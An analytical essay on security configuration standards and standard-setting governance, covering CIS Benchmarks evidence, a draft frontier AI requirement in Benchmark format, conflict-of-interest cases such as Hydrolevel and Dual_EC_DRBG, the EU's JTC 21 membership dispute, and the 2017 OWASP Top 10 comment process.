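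Organizations have a reason to adopt the Benchmarks because auditors accept them, whether or not the settings stop attacks. CIS quotes a security architect for the State of Minnesota who likes them because he can easily show an auditor that the state's devices comply.

### Are the settings correct, followed and protective?

The best evidence on correctness comes from *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (Stöckle, Grobauer and Pretschner, 2020). The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, built a tool that reads a configuration guide and applies its rules. They tried it on 12 CIS Benchmarks for Windows, Microsoft Office and two browsers, which together had 2,014 rules that CIS-CAT could check. Fresh installations met 17.7% of the rules, compared with 97.6% after the tool had applied the guides.

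They attribute the remaining 49 failures, about one rule in 40, to errors in the guides. For one Word rule, the automated check expected a different value from the one the written instructions produce. Another rule's title was about disabling a feature, but its instructions enabled it. One mistake came from Microsoft, which had misspelt "retrieve" in a template. This is a good record for documents of such length, but the experiment tested only whether the instructions and the checks agree, not whether the settings are wise.

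Studies of whether organisations follow the rules are small. Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues (2023), in *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules*, looked at two municipalities in southern Germany whose systems met 12% and 35% of the rules in their configuration guide. Staff there said they needed their systems constantly available and didn't want to risk breaking them. The fear has some basis, since a test system at Siemens worked only after the team dropped 9 of the 500 rules in a CIS guide. Finding those nine is hard, because reviewing some 410 unmet rules at a minute each would take more than six hours, and the reviewer would still be guessing about side effects.

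Stöckle and Sammereier's team therefore automated the search. Trying every combination of 507 rules is impossible, but 20 well-chosen configurations cover every on/off combination of each pair of rules. Catching faults that involve three or more rules together takes more configurations, up to 5,545 in their work. The program applies each configuration to a virtual machine, tests whether the software still works, and infers which rules caused the failures. It found the rules responsible for problems that Siemens administrators had described.

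Some administrators who do apply the rules don't understand them. Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Paranoia to Compliance*, analysed 316 questions about hardening posted on Stack Exchange help sites between 2017 and 2023. They found people applying guidelines blindly, sometimes only because a regulation required it. One person wanted a script that would show whether software was "CIS compliant", to avoid proving every point by hand. People with no difficulties don't post questions, so the sample can't show how common this is.

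Evidence that the Benchmarks prevent break-ins is thin. The most striking number comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The company matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of insurance claims and other reported incidents. For each security measure, it divided the probability of an incident among companies without the measure by the probability among companies with it. Tools that automatically enforce configuration settings had the highest ratio, 5.58, and the next measure had 2.92. At a ratio of 5.58, if 2% of the companies with such tools had an incident, about 11% of those without them did.

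But 96% of companies said they had such tools, so the ratio depends on the 4% that didn't, and those companies may have neglected much else. The analysis looked at each measure in isolation. It also gave a ratio of 0.85 to requiring a second proof of identity from administrators, which, read literally, means that the precaution is associated with more incidents. The question covered enforced settings of any kind, not the CIS Benchmarks in particular. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* announced the 2025 follow-up, in which hardening was not among the four most effective measures.

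Busch and colleagues also cite Rose and others, who studied five large breaches and identified benchmark rules that might have prevented or limited them. Studies like this help in choosing rules, but they leave out organisations that followed the rules and were breached anyway.

A failed check can also overstate the danger, since a weak setting on a machine that no attacker can reach may matter little. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that reviewed 9,967 cloud security findings rated "high". The agent changed the rating of 75% of them, and about half its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the faulty component. None of these studies compares breaches at organisations that apply a CIS Benchmark with breaches at similar organisations that don't.

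### A frontier AI requirement in the Benchmark format

The Benchmarks have succeeded on this modest evidence partly because mistakes usually do little harm. An administrator can try a setting on a spare machine and usually reverse it. Stöckle and Sammereier's team found a few rules they could not reverse, but they could delete the virtual machine and start again. CIS advises testing every Benchmark in a trial environment first.

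The previous section's example, a limit on helping novices make a pathogen, might look like this in the Benchmark format.

| Part | Draft entry | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ensure that the model gives a novice no substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. | "Substantial" has no unit, so there is no value to set. |
| Profile | Level 1 for all models, with stricter Level 2 rules for the most capable. | A developer that picks the lower level puts other people at risk. |
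| Rationale | With the model's advice, an untrained attacker could start an epidemic. | The threat is plausible, but there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. |
| Impact | Safeguards will also block some legitimate biologists. | This part works, though the people who bear the costs may not be the people whom the rule protects. |
| Audit | Give novices laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. | The trial is slow and must use harmless substitutes. Another laboratory with other tasks may get a different answer. |
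| Remediation | Retrain the model, filter its answers, restrict access or withdraw it. | Nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied, or a pathogen that is already spreading. |
| Default value | The model's behaviour without safeguards. | Nobody knows it before testing, and each new model has a different one. |

The audit changes most. Checking the password setting takes one look, but to check a model's safeguards, testers might send it dangerous requests and count how often it helps. If it refuses all *n* requests, and the trials are independent, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 refusals in a row, the model could still fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million refusals in a row, and the result would hold only if real attackers asked in the same ways as the testers.

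Knowing the exact failure rate would not settle whether it is acceptable. The number 14 is also a judgement, but an organisation that finds it too strict or too lax can choose another and accept the consequences. That freedom to ignore a rule makes up for CIS's lack of appeals, but it does not protect people who might die in an epidemic, because they cannot choose a different limit. A group that sets the acceptable failure rate therefore needs a mandate from outside itself, however good its biologists are.

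A capability threshold also leaves open what should happen when a model crosses it, whereas a failed audit in a Benchmark leads straight to the remediation. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to several groups of ChatGPT users. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* that the model had reached the level OpenAI calls critical for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had to decide for its own product which safeguards, if any, would make the release acceptable.

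The format suits the security measures around a model much better. For example, a rule could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. An auditor can try to copy a test file with only one person's approval and check that the system refuses. The remediation is a change of permissions, and the rationale is the familiar danger of a thief or a dishonest employee. Security specialists could write dozens of such rules, and other specialists could check them.

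CIS has begun related work. SecurityInformed's *CIS* reports that the organization is developing guides with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security, including one on the environments in which AI agents run. The guides will extend the CIS Controls, a broader list of security practices, to problems such as agents' access to tools and other software.

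## Handling conflicts of interest and industry participation

The Center for Internet Security lets a software company's employees help write the Benchmark for their employer's own product. These employees often know the product better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to defend its default settings. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a drafter's judgement about the text. Having a conflict of interest is not misconduct, and the stake isn't always money. A researcher may want a standard to require the test she invented, and a campaigner may want it to support the position he has spent years promoting.

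Excluding everyone with a stake can make a standard less accurate, because insiders catch errors that others miss. It can also reduce uptake, because companies are more likely to resist rules they had no say in. But companies that do take part may shape the text to suit their own interests. They may sometimes want strict rules, because a company that already meets a strict rule benefits when a competitor cannot. Volunteer projects have this problem too. Critics of a 2017 draft of the OWASP Top 10 suspected that one entry served a vendor's product.

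### An interpretation, a hidden client, a secret number and a packed meeting

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 US states had adopted by the early 1980s. One paragraph required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that had a time delay.

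A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant paragraph of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to draw a negative answer. As usual, ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. The rules let him do this without consulting the subcommittee, as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

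In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for a misleading interpretation of its code by two of its volunteer officials, although the society had neither approved their scheme nor gained from it. The two men had used the authority that ASME's name gave them. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, called such organisations "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity" and reasoned that liability would push them to police their own officers. The scheme did not change the code's text, so rules on conflicts of interest need to cover interpretation as well as drafting.

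Undisclosed affiliations caused trouble in IEEE's 802.20 mobile broadband project. People joined the working group and voted as individuals. Rival companies complained that the chip company Qualcomm and its allies dominated the group, and the chair turned out to have done consulting work for Qualcomm. In June 2006 IEEE's standards board suspended the project until October, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. It then appointed officers without a stake in the outcome, made members declare their affiliations and later counted votes by company instead of by person. The group finished its standard in 2008, but the standard found little commercial use.

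The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a conflict of interest when it promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random-looking numbers that encryption keys depend on. The agency protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, and other standards writers relied on its expertise. ISO included the method in a standard in 2005, and NIST did so in 2006.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Each round outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and takes the x-coordinate of sP as the next secret. If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can recover the point sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying sQ by d then gives sP, which reveals the next secret and therefore every later output. People who don't know d have no practical way to find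 it.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but the method stayed in the standards. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described the agency as the sole editor of the standard. NIST advised against using the method that month and later removed it. No public document proves that the NSA knows d, but outsiders could not rule it out because they could not check how the points were chosen.

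Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that the affair made some governments and companies more eager to write their own encryption standards. Yet almost a decade later, no credible alternative to NIST had emerged. NIST had a record of open competitions in which cryptographers spend years attacking one another's designs. A new body for frontier AI would have no such record to rely on after a scandal.

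In 1980 the members of the National Fire Protection Association voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many US states and cities adopt as law. Conduit is the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit stood to lose sales, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The largest of them, Allied Tube & Conduit, brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The association's expert panel had supported the proposal, but the members rejected it by 394 votes to 390.

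The association's governing council decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them, and it let the result stand. A jury then awarded Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law tripled. The Supreme Court sided with Indian Head in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). It held that the steel companies could argue against plastic conduit on its merits, but could not bias the process by packing the meeting with people who shared their financial interest.

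### How much ordinary conflicts matter

Lawsuits and scandals expose extreme cases but give little indication of how often an ordinary financial tie changes a text. The best evidence comes from medicine, where many groups write guidelines on the same treatments, so researchers can compare panels with and without ties to manufacturers. In a 2020 systematic review in the *BMJ*, Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled studies that made this comparison. They calculated a relative risk, which is the probability of a favourable recommendation from authors with financial conflicts divided by the probability from authors without them.

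| Type of document | Documents compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means that if 50 of every 100 guidelines without conflicts favoured a treatment, 63 of every 100 with conflicts would. The interval for the 86 guidelines alone runs from a slight reduction to an increase of two-thirds, which is too wide to show whether guidelines with conflicts favour treatments more often. The interval for the combined result excludes a relative risk of 1, but most of the documents behind that result are not guidelines.

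The figures may also overstate the effect of money. In 15 of the 21 studies in the review, the documents the researchers compared could have differed in other ways, such as the drug or the patients they concerned. Companies also tend to hire doctors who already think well of their products, so a doctor's favorable opinion can lead to a financial tie as well as result from one.

One study in the review looked at professional interests instead of payments. Guidelines on breast cancer screening were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening if their authors included radiologists, the specialists who read the scans. The study covered only 12 guidelines, so this estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists may have been protecting their specialty or may have known the evidence better, and counting recommendations cannot show which explanation is right.

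A frontier AI panel might be more vulnerable to conflicts of interest than a medical one. A medical panel that recommends a drug usually has to reckon with randomised trials that anyone can read. A panel that limits how much an AI model may help with pathogens has few such results, so its members' prior opinions and interests can influence its decision more.

### Safeguards and their costs

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. Participants declare relevant ties so that others can take them into account. Disclosure rules must cover funding as well as employment, because an employer's name can hide a client's interest. IEEE's rules now define an affiliation as any person or organisation that gives financial or material support to a member's participation, so a consultant whose client pays for her time has to name the client.

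Declarations aren't always complete. Neuman and colleagues (2011) checked the panels behind 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. Of the 73 members who had formally declared no conflicts, eight had at least one. Even honest disclosure can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't have to, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

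Recusal means that conflicted people stay out of a particular decision. It would have been enough in the Hydrolevel case, where two officers could have passed the letter to colleagues. A milder version lets conflicted experts present evidence and answer questions but has them leave before the vote. Recusal is harder in small fields, where a strict rule may leave nobody who understands the subject. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended a compromise for medical guideline panels, in which chairs have no conflicts and conflicted members are a minority.

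Balance quotas, such as the ANSI criteria's one-third limit on safety committees, cap each interest group's share of the seats. Someone has to sort members into groups, and consultants don't fit well into any of them. Someone also has to fund the groups that can't afford to attend. According to the European Commission, the EU's grants for this purpose average €1.65 million a year to an organisation for small businesses, €1.37 million to one for consumers, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the trade unions. These grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover all of European standardisation, not just AI.

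Voting by organisation gives each company one vote. This removes the advantage of sending many employees to a meeting, but companies can still recruit suppliers, subsidiaries and consultants that count as separate organisations. The rule also prevents engineers from voting against their employers, and gives a company with ten customers the same weight as one with ten million.

The most expensive safeguard is a paid board whose members cut their outside ties. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has seven full-time members, who must leave their firms before joining. A separate foundation appoints them. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies have paid for the board through a compulsory levy based on their market value, so no company can threaten to withdraw a donation.

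The board's members still faced pressure from outside. In 1993 they proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, and in May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The board backed down and asked mainly for disclosure. It required the expense in 2004, although the House of Representatives had passed a bill to block most of the change. By then the board had its levy, but the Enron accounting scandal had also weakened its opponents, so it is hard to know how much the levy helped.

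| Safeguard | Hydrolevel | IEEE 802.20 | Dual_EC_DRBG | Allied Tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little help, unless the officers also admitted to drafting the question | Would have exposed the chair's consulting work | Little help: NIST knew the NSA was involved | Little help: the recruits could have declared who paid and still voted |
| Recusal | Would have prevented it | Would have removed the chair but not the voters | Would have cost NIST its best-informed adviser | Unworkable: makers of both kinds of conduit had a stake |
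| Balance quotas | No help: two people were enough | Would have helped once IEEE knew the affiliations | No help: a single trusted participant was enough | Would have worked if they covered the final meeting |
| Voting by organisation | No help: nobody voted | IEEE's own eventual remedy | No help | Would have cut Allied's employees to one vote, but not its independent sales agents |
| Paid board without ties | Would have prevented it if the board also interpreted the code | Would have prevented it | Would have helped only if the board had its own cryptographers | Would have prevented it by taking the vote from the meeting |

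None of these safeguards would have handled Dual_EC_DRBG well, but a technical rule would have. Cryptographers can generate constants such as P and Q from a public phrase by a published procedure, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody planted a secret. Similarly, a developer or agency that proposes an AI safety test could hand over the data, the scoring code and the reasons for each cut-off, so that an independent team can reproduce the result. Some tests for biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, so a few cleared reviewers would have to check those in private.

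Developers' employees know their models best, so they could draft the test methods for a frontier AI standard, answer questions and point out errors. They would be recused from setting the limits and issuing interpretations, which would fall to a small paid board with no stake in any developer. Board members who used to work for a developer may still hold its shares and would have to sell them. This would shrink the pool of candidates and deter some of the best. Funding the board would be easier, since a levy of 0.03% would raise $30 million a year if developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion.

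### Two counts of the EU's AI standards committee

The best-documented current dispute about industry's role concerns Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards, including the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret the Act's protections for fundamental rights.

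JTC 21 publishes no list of its members. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one. The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as involved, and added a few names from sources such as conference pages. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and the other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

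The committee's own survey seems to contradict this. The European Commission reports that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for a task group of the committee, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants in spring 2025 and notes that the sample may not be fully representative.

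Both figures could be accurate, because the result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. The Observatory groups them with corporations, reasoning that companies pay them to speak. The survey let participants describe themselves, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose "independent". The Commission does not define "independent" or give a figure for each group.

| How to count the Observatory's 143 people | Corporate share |
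|---|---|
| Corporations and all consultancies | 78 people, 55% |
| The same, but with seven consultants counted as independent | 71 people, just under 50% |
| Corporations only | 54 people, 38% |

The people missing from each sample could also change the result. The survey's majority means at least 74 of its 146 respondents. With exactly 74, the groups in that majority would make up only 38% of the committee if all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, and 63% if none did. The Commission told the Observatory that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the Observatory had missed at least 57. With a total of 200, the corporate and consultancy share could be anywhere from 39% to about 68%.

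The Observatory saw no reason to expect some groups to advertise their membership more than others. That is doubtful, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little. The survey's weakness is that nobody checked respondents' descriptions of themselves against who pays for their time. Only a list of every member's employers and clients would settle the matter.

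### Headcounts and influence

Even a perfect list would not measure influence. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves or their companies and try to reach consensus. Only national standards bodies vote on strategic questions and drafts, and each forms its position in a "mirror committee" of national participants. The trade unions' and consumers' organisations can speak but not vote.

The Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch mirror committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions who, it turned out, "all have the same line manager". This is the same problem as in 802.20, except that nationality hides the affiliation. The account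 comes from one person, but Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for a European consumer organisation, also described experts from different countries defending the same company's comments.

Governments have done little to widen participation in national standardisation. In the High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no contact point to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. National labels can also hide non-profit participants. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that staff of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the committee's November 2025 meeting as members of national delegations.

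Industry does not control every important post. A representative of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The Observatory's interviewees thought the few active civil society experts were improving the text. But an officer of one national committee said about 20 people followed its work closely and at most five wrote the standards. In a group that small, one well-prepared company can have more influence than its share of the seats suggests.

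The choice of a starting draft can matter even more. According to the Observatory's interviewees, large American companies pushed to use the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the Act's requirement for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at ISO and IEC and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission explained that the two texts mean different things by "risk", since the ISO standard deals with risks to the organisation and the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable.

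That check didn't depend on anyone's affiliation, because officials compared the text with the law and found that it didn't fit. The Commission also had about a dozen officials review all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and will assess the final versions before it cites them. Such a review works best where a law gives reviewers something definite to compare the text with, and would be much weaker for a frontier AI limit that no legislator had defined.

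### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's decision

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it cited the survey that put other groups above half, but also said it held no official statistics. Its main defence is that private companies can reasonably take an active part, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical and industry expertise and those companies will be the main users of the specifications. This argument does not depend on whether industry has a majority.

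Companies' expertise is a good reason to include them, but it does not mean that they need a majority or that their affiliations should stay secret. The argument about users leaves out the people whom the Act protects, such as job applicants rejected by an AI system, who will never apply the standard but will be harmed if it is weak.

The secrecy rules are narrower than the Observatory suggests. It quotes the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, but the full sentence applies this to the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. Still, the minutes aren't public, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. In August 2025 the Commission told the Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission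 was relying on the committee to represent a fair range of interests without knowing whom the experts worked for.

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked for public affiliations, declarations of consultants' clients, published minutes and better balance, modelled on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed to court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and asked the Commission how it monitored the bodies that write them.

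The Commission rejected the expert-group model, arguing that those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This answers only part of the request. The 2016 rules ask for such declarations from people whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity, and have separate categories for organisations and for people who openly represent an interest. Publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone. On that point, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which relies on selling standards. That is a reason to protect drafts, but hardly a reason to withhold a list of employers.

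The Commission also argued that the public has no overriding interest in seeing minutes and similar papers, because draft standards have no legal effect until the Commission cites them. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had left open the question of preparatory documents. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

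Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had subjected their texts to meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

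The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't establish who dominates JTC 21. She supervises EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, and she cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The committee can therefore keep its members' affiliations private unless the Commission presses it to disclose them or CEN and CENELEC change their rules.

A body writing a frontier AI standard could avoid this dispute by collecting the information when people join. Each participant would name their employer, whoever pays for their participation, and any AI developers they have as clients or hold shares in. The body would publish these disclosures with each working group's membership list and define its categories before counting anyone. Some consultants would refuse because their contracts keep clients' names confidential. They could still send comments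 but not vote.

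## Taking and answering public comments

People who can't vote on a standard can often comment on the draft. Outsiders find errors because they work with products, laws or laboratories that nobody in the drafting group knows. They may also notice that a rule suits one of its drafters. Objectors who get a reasoned answer may accept a text they would otherwise have fought.

Each of these benefits requires something different from the process. One well-informed comment is enough to correct an error, even if many people disagree with it. Outsiders can detect bias only if they can see the draft and the evidence behind it, and know who employs the drafters. Acceptance depends mostly on the replies to comments, because people who hear nothing back will assume that nobody read theirs.

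### From notice to second round

The drafting body first announces where affected people can find the draft, how they can comment and by when. ANSI requires a comment period of at least 30 days if the text is short enough to print in its weekly bulletin, 45 days if people can get it electronically, and 60 days otherwise. Ideally anyone can read the draft, but the payment card council sends its drafts only to member organisations and assessors. If the body also publishes its data and reasons, commenters can challenge the argument as well as the wording.

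The comments then go into a log. ISO's template gives each comment a row, with columns for the sender, the clause, the type of point (general, technical or editorial), the proposed new wording and the committee's answer. Asking for new wording saves the committee from vague complaints. It also discourages people who can see a problem but can't draft a fix, so a body that wants to hear from patients or tenants should accept comments without proposed wording.

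The committee accepts the comment, accepts part of it or rejects it, and its answer is called a disposition. ANSI requires standards developers to send objectors the disposition and the reasons in writing. Courts read the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as similarly requiring US federal agencies to respond to significant comments.

If the changes alter what the standard requires, the body should open a second round of comments, because nobody outside it has seen the new requirement. ANSI requires this for substantive changes. American courts apply a looser test to regulations and ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Drafters can also plan several rounds from the start, as the drafters of the EU's code of practice did.

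### The rejected draft of the OWASP Top 10

OWASP published the first Top 10, its ranking of security risks in web applications, in 2003. Jeff Williams wrote that version, and he and Dave Wichers led the project until 2017. According to a June 2017 OWASP debrief, the 2004 edition had no data behind it, and the 2007 edition combined public vulnerability reports with the leaders' judgement.

In April 2017 Williams and Wichers published a release candidate of the *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017), a draft that would become final unless comments changed it. It drew on data from 11 firms about more than 50,000 applications. The two men invited comments until 30 June, by email to a mailing list or privately to Wichers. Anyone who wanted to replace an entry had to propose a complete list of ten, with reasons. Williams and Wichers promised to catalogue the non-private comments, but only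 alongside the final release, when it would be too late to dispute how they had handled them.

The trouble came from a new entry, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", which covered applications that could not detect, respond to and block attacks. Its suggested remedies included web application firewalls, which filter incoming traffic, and runtime application self-protection (RASP), which builds the defence into the running program. Williams was co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold a RASP product and had supplied some of the data. His post on the company's blog, *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10* (2017), introduced A7 and recommended the product in the same paragraph.

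The blogger juerkkil (2017) reported an accusation that Contrast had lobbied to get A7 on to the list. Contrast's chief technology officer was one of the list's two authors, so the company had little need to lobby. *OWASP Top 10 2017* (Johansson, 2018), a slide deck prepared with material from the project's next leader, sums up the complaint as "failure to buy a tool", from a vendor that both set the standard and owned the market. The security writer Miessler (2017) thought the draft lost authority by promoting specific companies and products.

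Another RASP seller, Waratek, asked OWASP to remove the entry, arguing that lacking a product is not a vulnerability in the classic sense and that the list's credibility depends on naming known risks. Its objection carries more weight than most because Waratek could have profited from the entry, though as a rival it also had little reason to want Contrast's chief technology officer defining the problem.

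Williams defended the entry in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017). He wrote that more than 20 vendors sold RASP, that free tools existed, and that Contrast gained far more from old entries such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form or address. He found it scary that attackers could probe most applications undetected until an attack worked. *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017), by the blogger raesene, recalled that nobody had dismissed two-factor authentication as a sales pitch for security tokens. But raesene was torn about the lack of statistics. The draft cited its data call as evidence that most applications lacked such protection, and raesene pointed out that no scanning tool reports that an application failed to block it.

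SecurityCurve warned that PCI DSS would incorporate the Top 10 more or less verbatim, so a vague entry could become a requirement that a shop had to meet in an audit.

In May, Matt Tesauro, an OWASP staff member who oversaw projects, replied that this was the most open release to date. He said that anyone could submit data, the data were public, and he had seen no violation of project policy. He was probably right about the policy, because no rule yet required a flagship project to have leaders from unrelated firms. The critics were mainly objecting to the lack of such a rule, so finding no violations did not address their complaint.

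Williams and Wichers then handed the project to Andrew van der Stock. OWASP dates the change to late May, while press accounts place it at the organisation's June summit. According to TechBeacon, participants at the summit rejected the draft. Van der Stock worked for Synopsys, which also sold security testing tools, so the project still had commercial ties, which he diluted by recruiting three co-leaders.

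The summit also agreed that flagship projects should have at least two leaders from different firms, that the Top 10's leaders should publish their reasoning, and that the community should choose up to two "forward-looking" entries. The leaders moved feedback from the mailing list to GitHub, where anyone can see who raised an issue and how the editors resolved it. Their August plan for OWASP added that developers must be able to deal with every entry without paid tools, which addresses the "failure to buy a tool" complaint.

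### Counting applications and ranking worries

The new leaders reopened the call for data and received more than 40 submissions, of which they could use 23, covering about 114,000 applications. They also changed their measure to an incidence rate, the percentage of applications in which testers found a weakness at least once. An automated tool may report the same weakness 4,000 times in one application, while a human tester reports it once and gives examples, so adding these reports together would give far more weight to the tools' findings.

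Incidence supplied one of four ratings, each from 1 to 3. The others were exploitability (how easily attackers can use the weakness), detectability and technical impact. OWASP's final 2017 document gives the formula:

Risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) ÷ 3 × impact

Injection scored (3 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 × 3 = 8.0 and came first. Van der Stock acknowledged that only prevalence had strong data behind it and that the other ratings were the team's best judgement. The ranking is sensitive to these judgements. If the team had rated injection's impact 2 instead of 3, it would have scored 5.3 and dropped to seventh.

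The team chose eight entries from data and planned to choose the other two by survey. It listed categories that had narrowly missed earlier lists or had come up in comments on the rejected draft, and asked people in the industry to rank their top four. It received 516 responses between 2 August and 18 September.

| Survey rank | Category | Score | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposure of private information | 748 | Put it under an existing entry, sensitive data exposure |
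| 2 | Cryptographic failures | 584 | Put it under the same entry |
| 3 | Deserialization of untrusted data (rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker may have altered) | 514 | Added it as A8 |
| 4 | Bypassing authorisation by changing an identifier, such as an account number | 493 | Put it under an existing entry, broken access control |
| 5 | Insufficient logging and monitoring | 440 | Added it as A10 |

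Somebody still had to decide which of the survey's favourites the list already covered. In October van der Stock told reporters that privacy would be one of the two additions, but by November OWASP had made it part of an older entry and added logging instead. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) records the earlier plan and reports that the team put off the second draft from 9 to 20 October to analyse late data. That left at most 24 days before the "Golden Master" of 13 November, for which OWASP invited only corrections and high-priority changes. OWASP published the final list on 20 November.

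Like the entry that caused the uproar, A10 covers applications that fail to notice attacks, and van der Stock conceded that many people saw it as a missing control rather than a weakness. But hundreds of people had ranked A10, and nobody could easily accuse its sponsors of selling a remedy. It was also narrower, since it did not require applications to block attackers automatically. The comparison suggests that both the process and the wording mattered, though it can't show how much each contributed.

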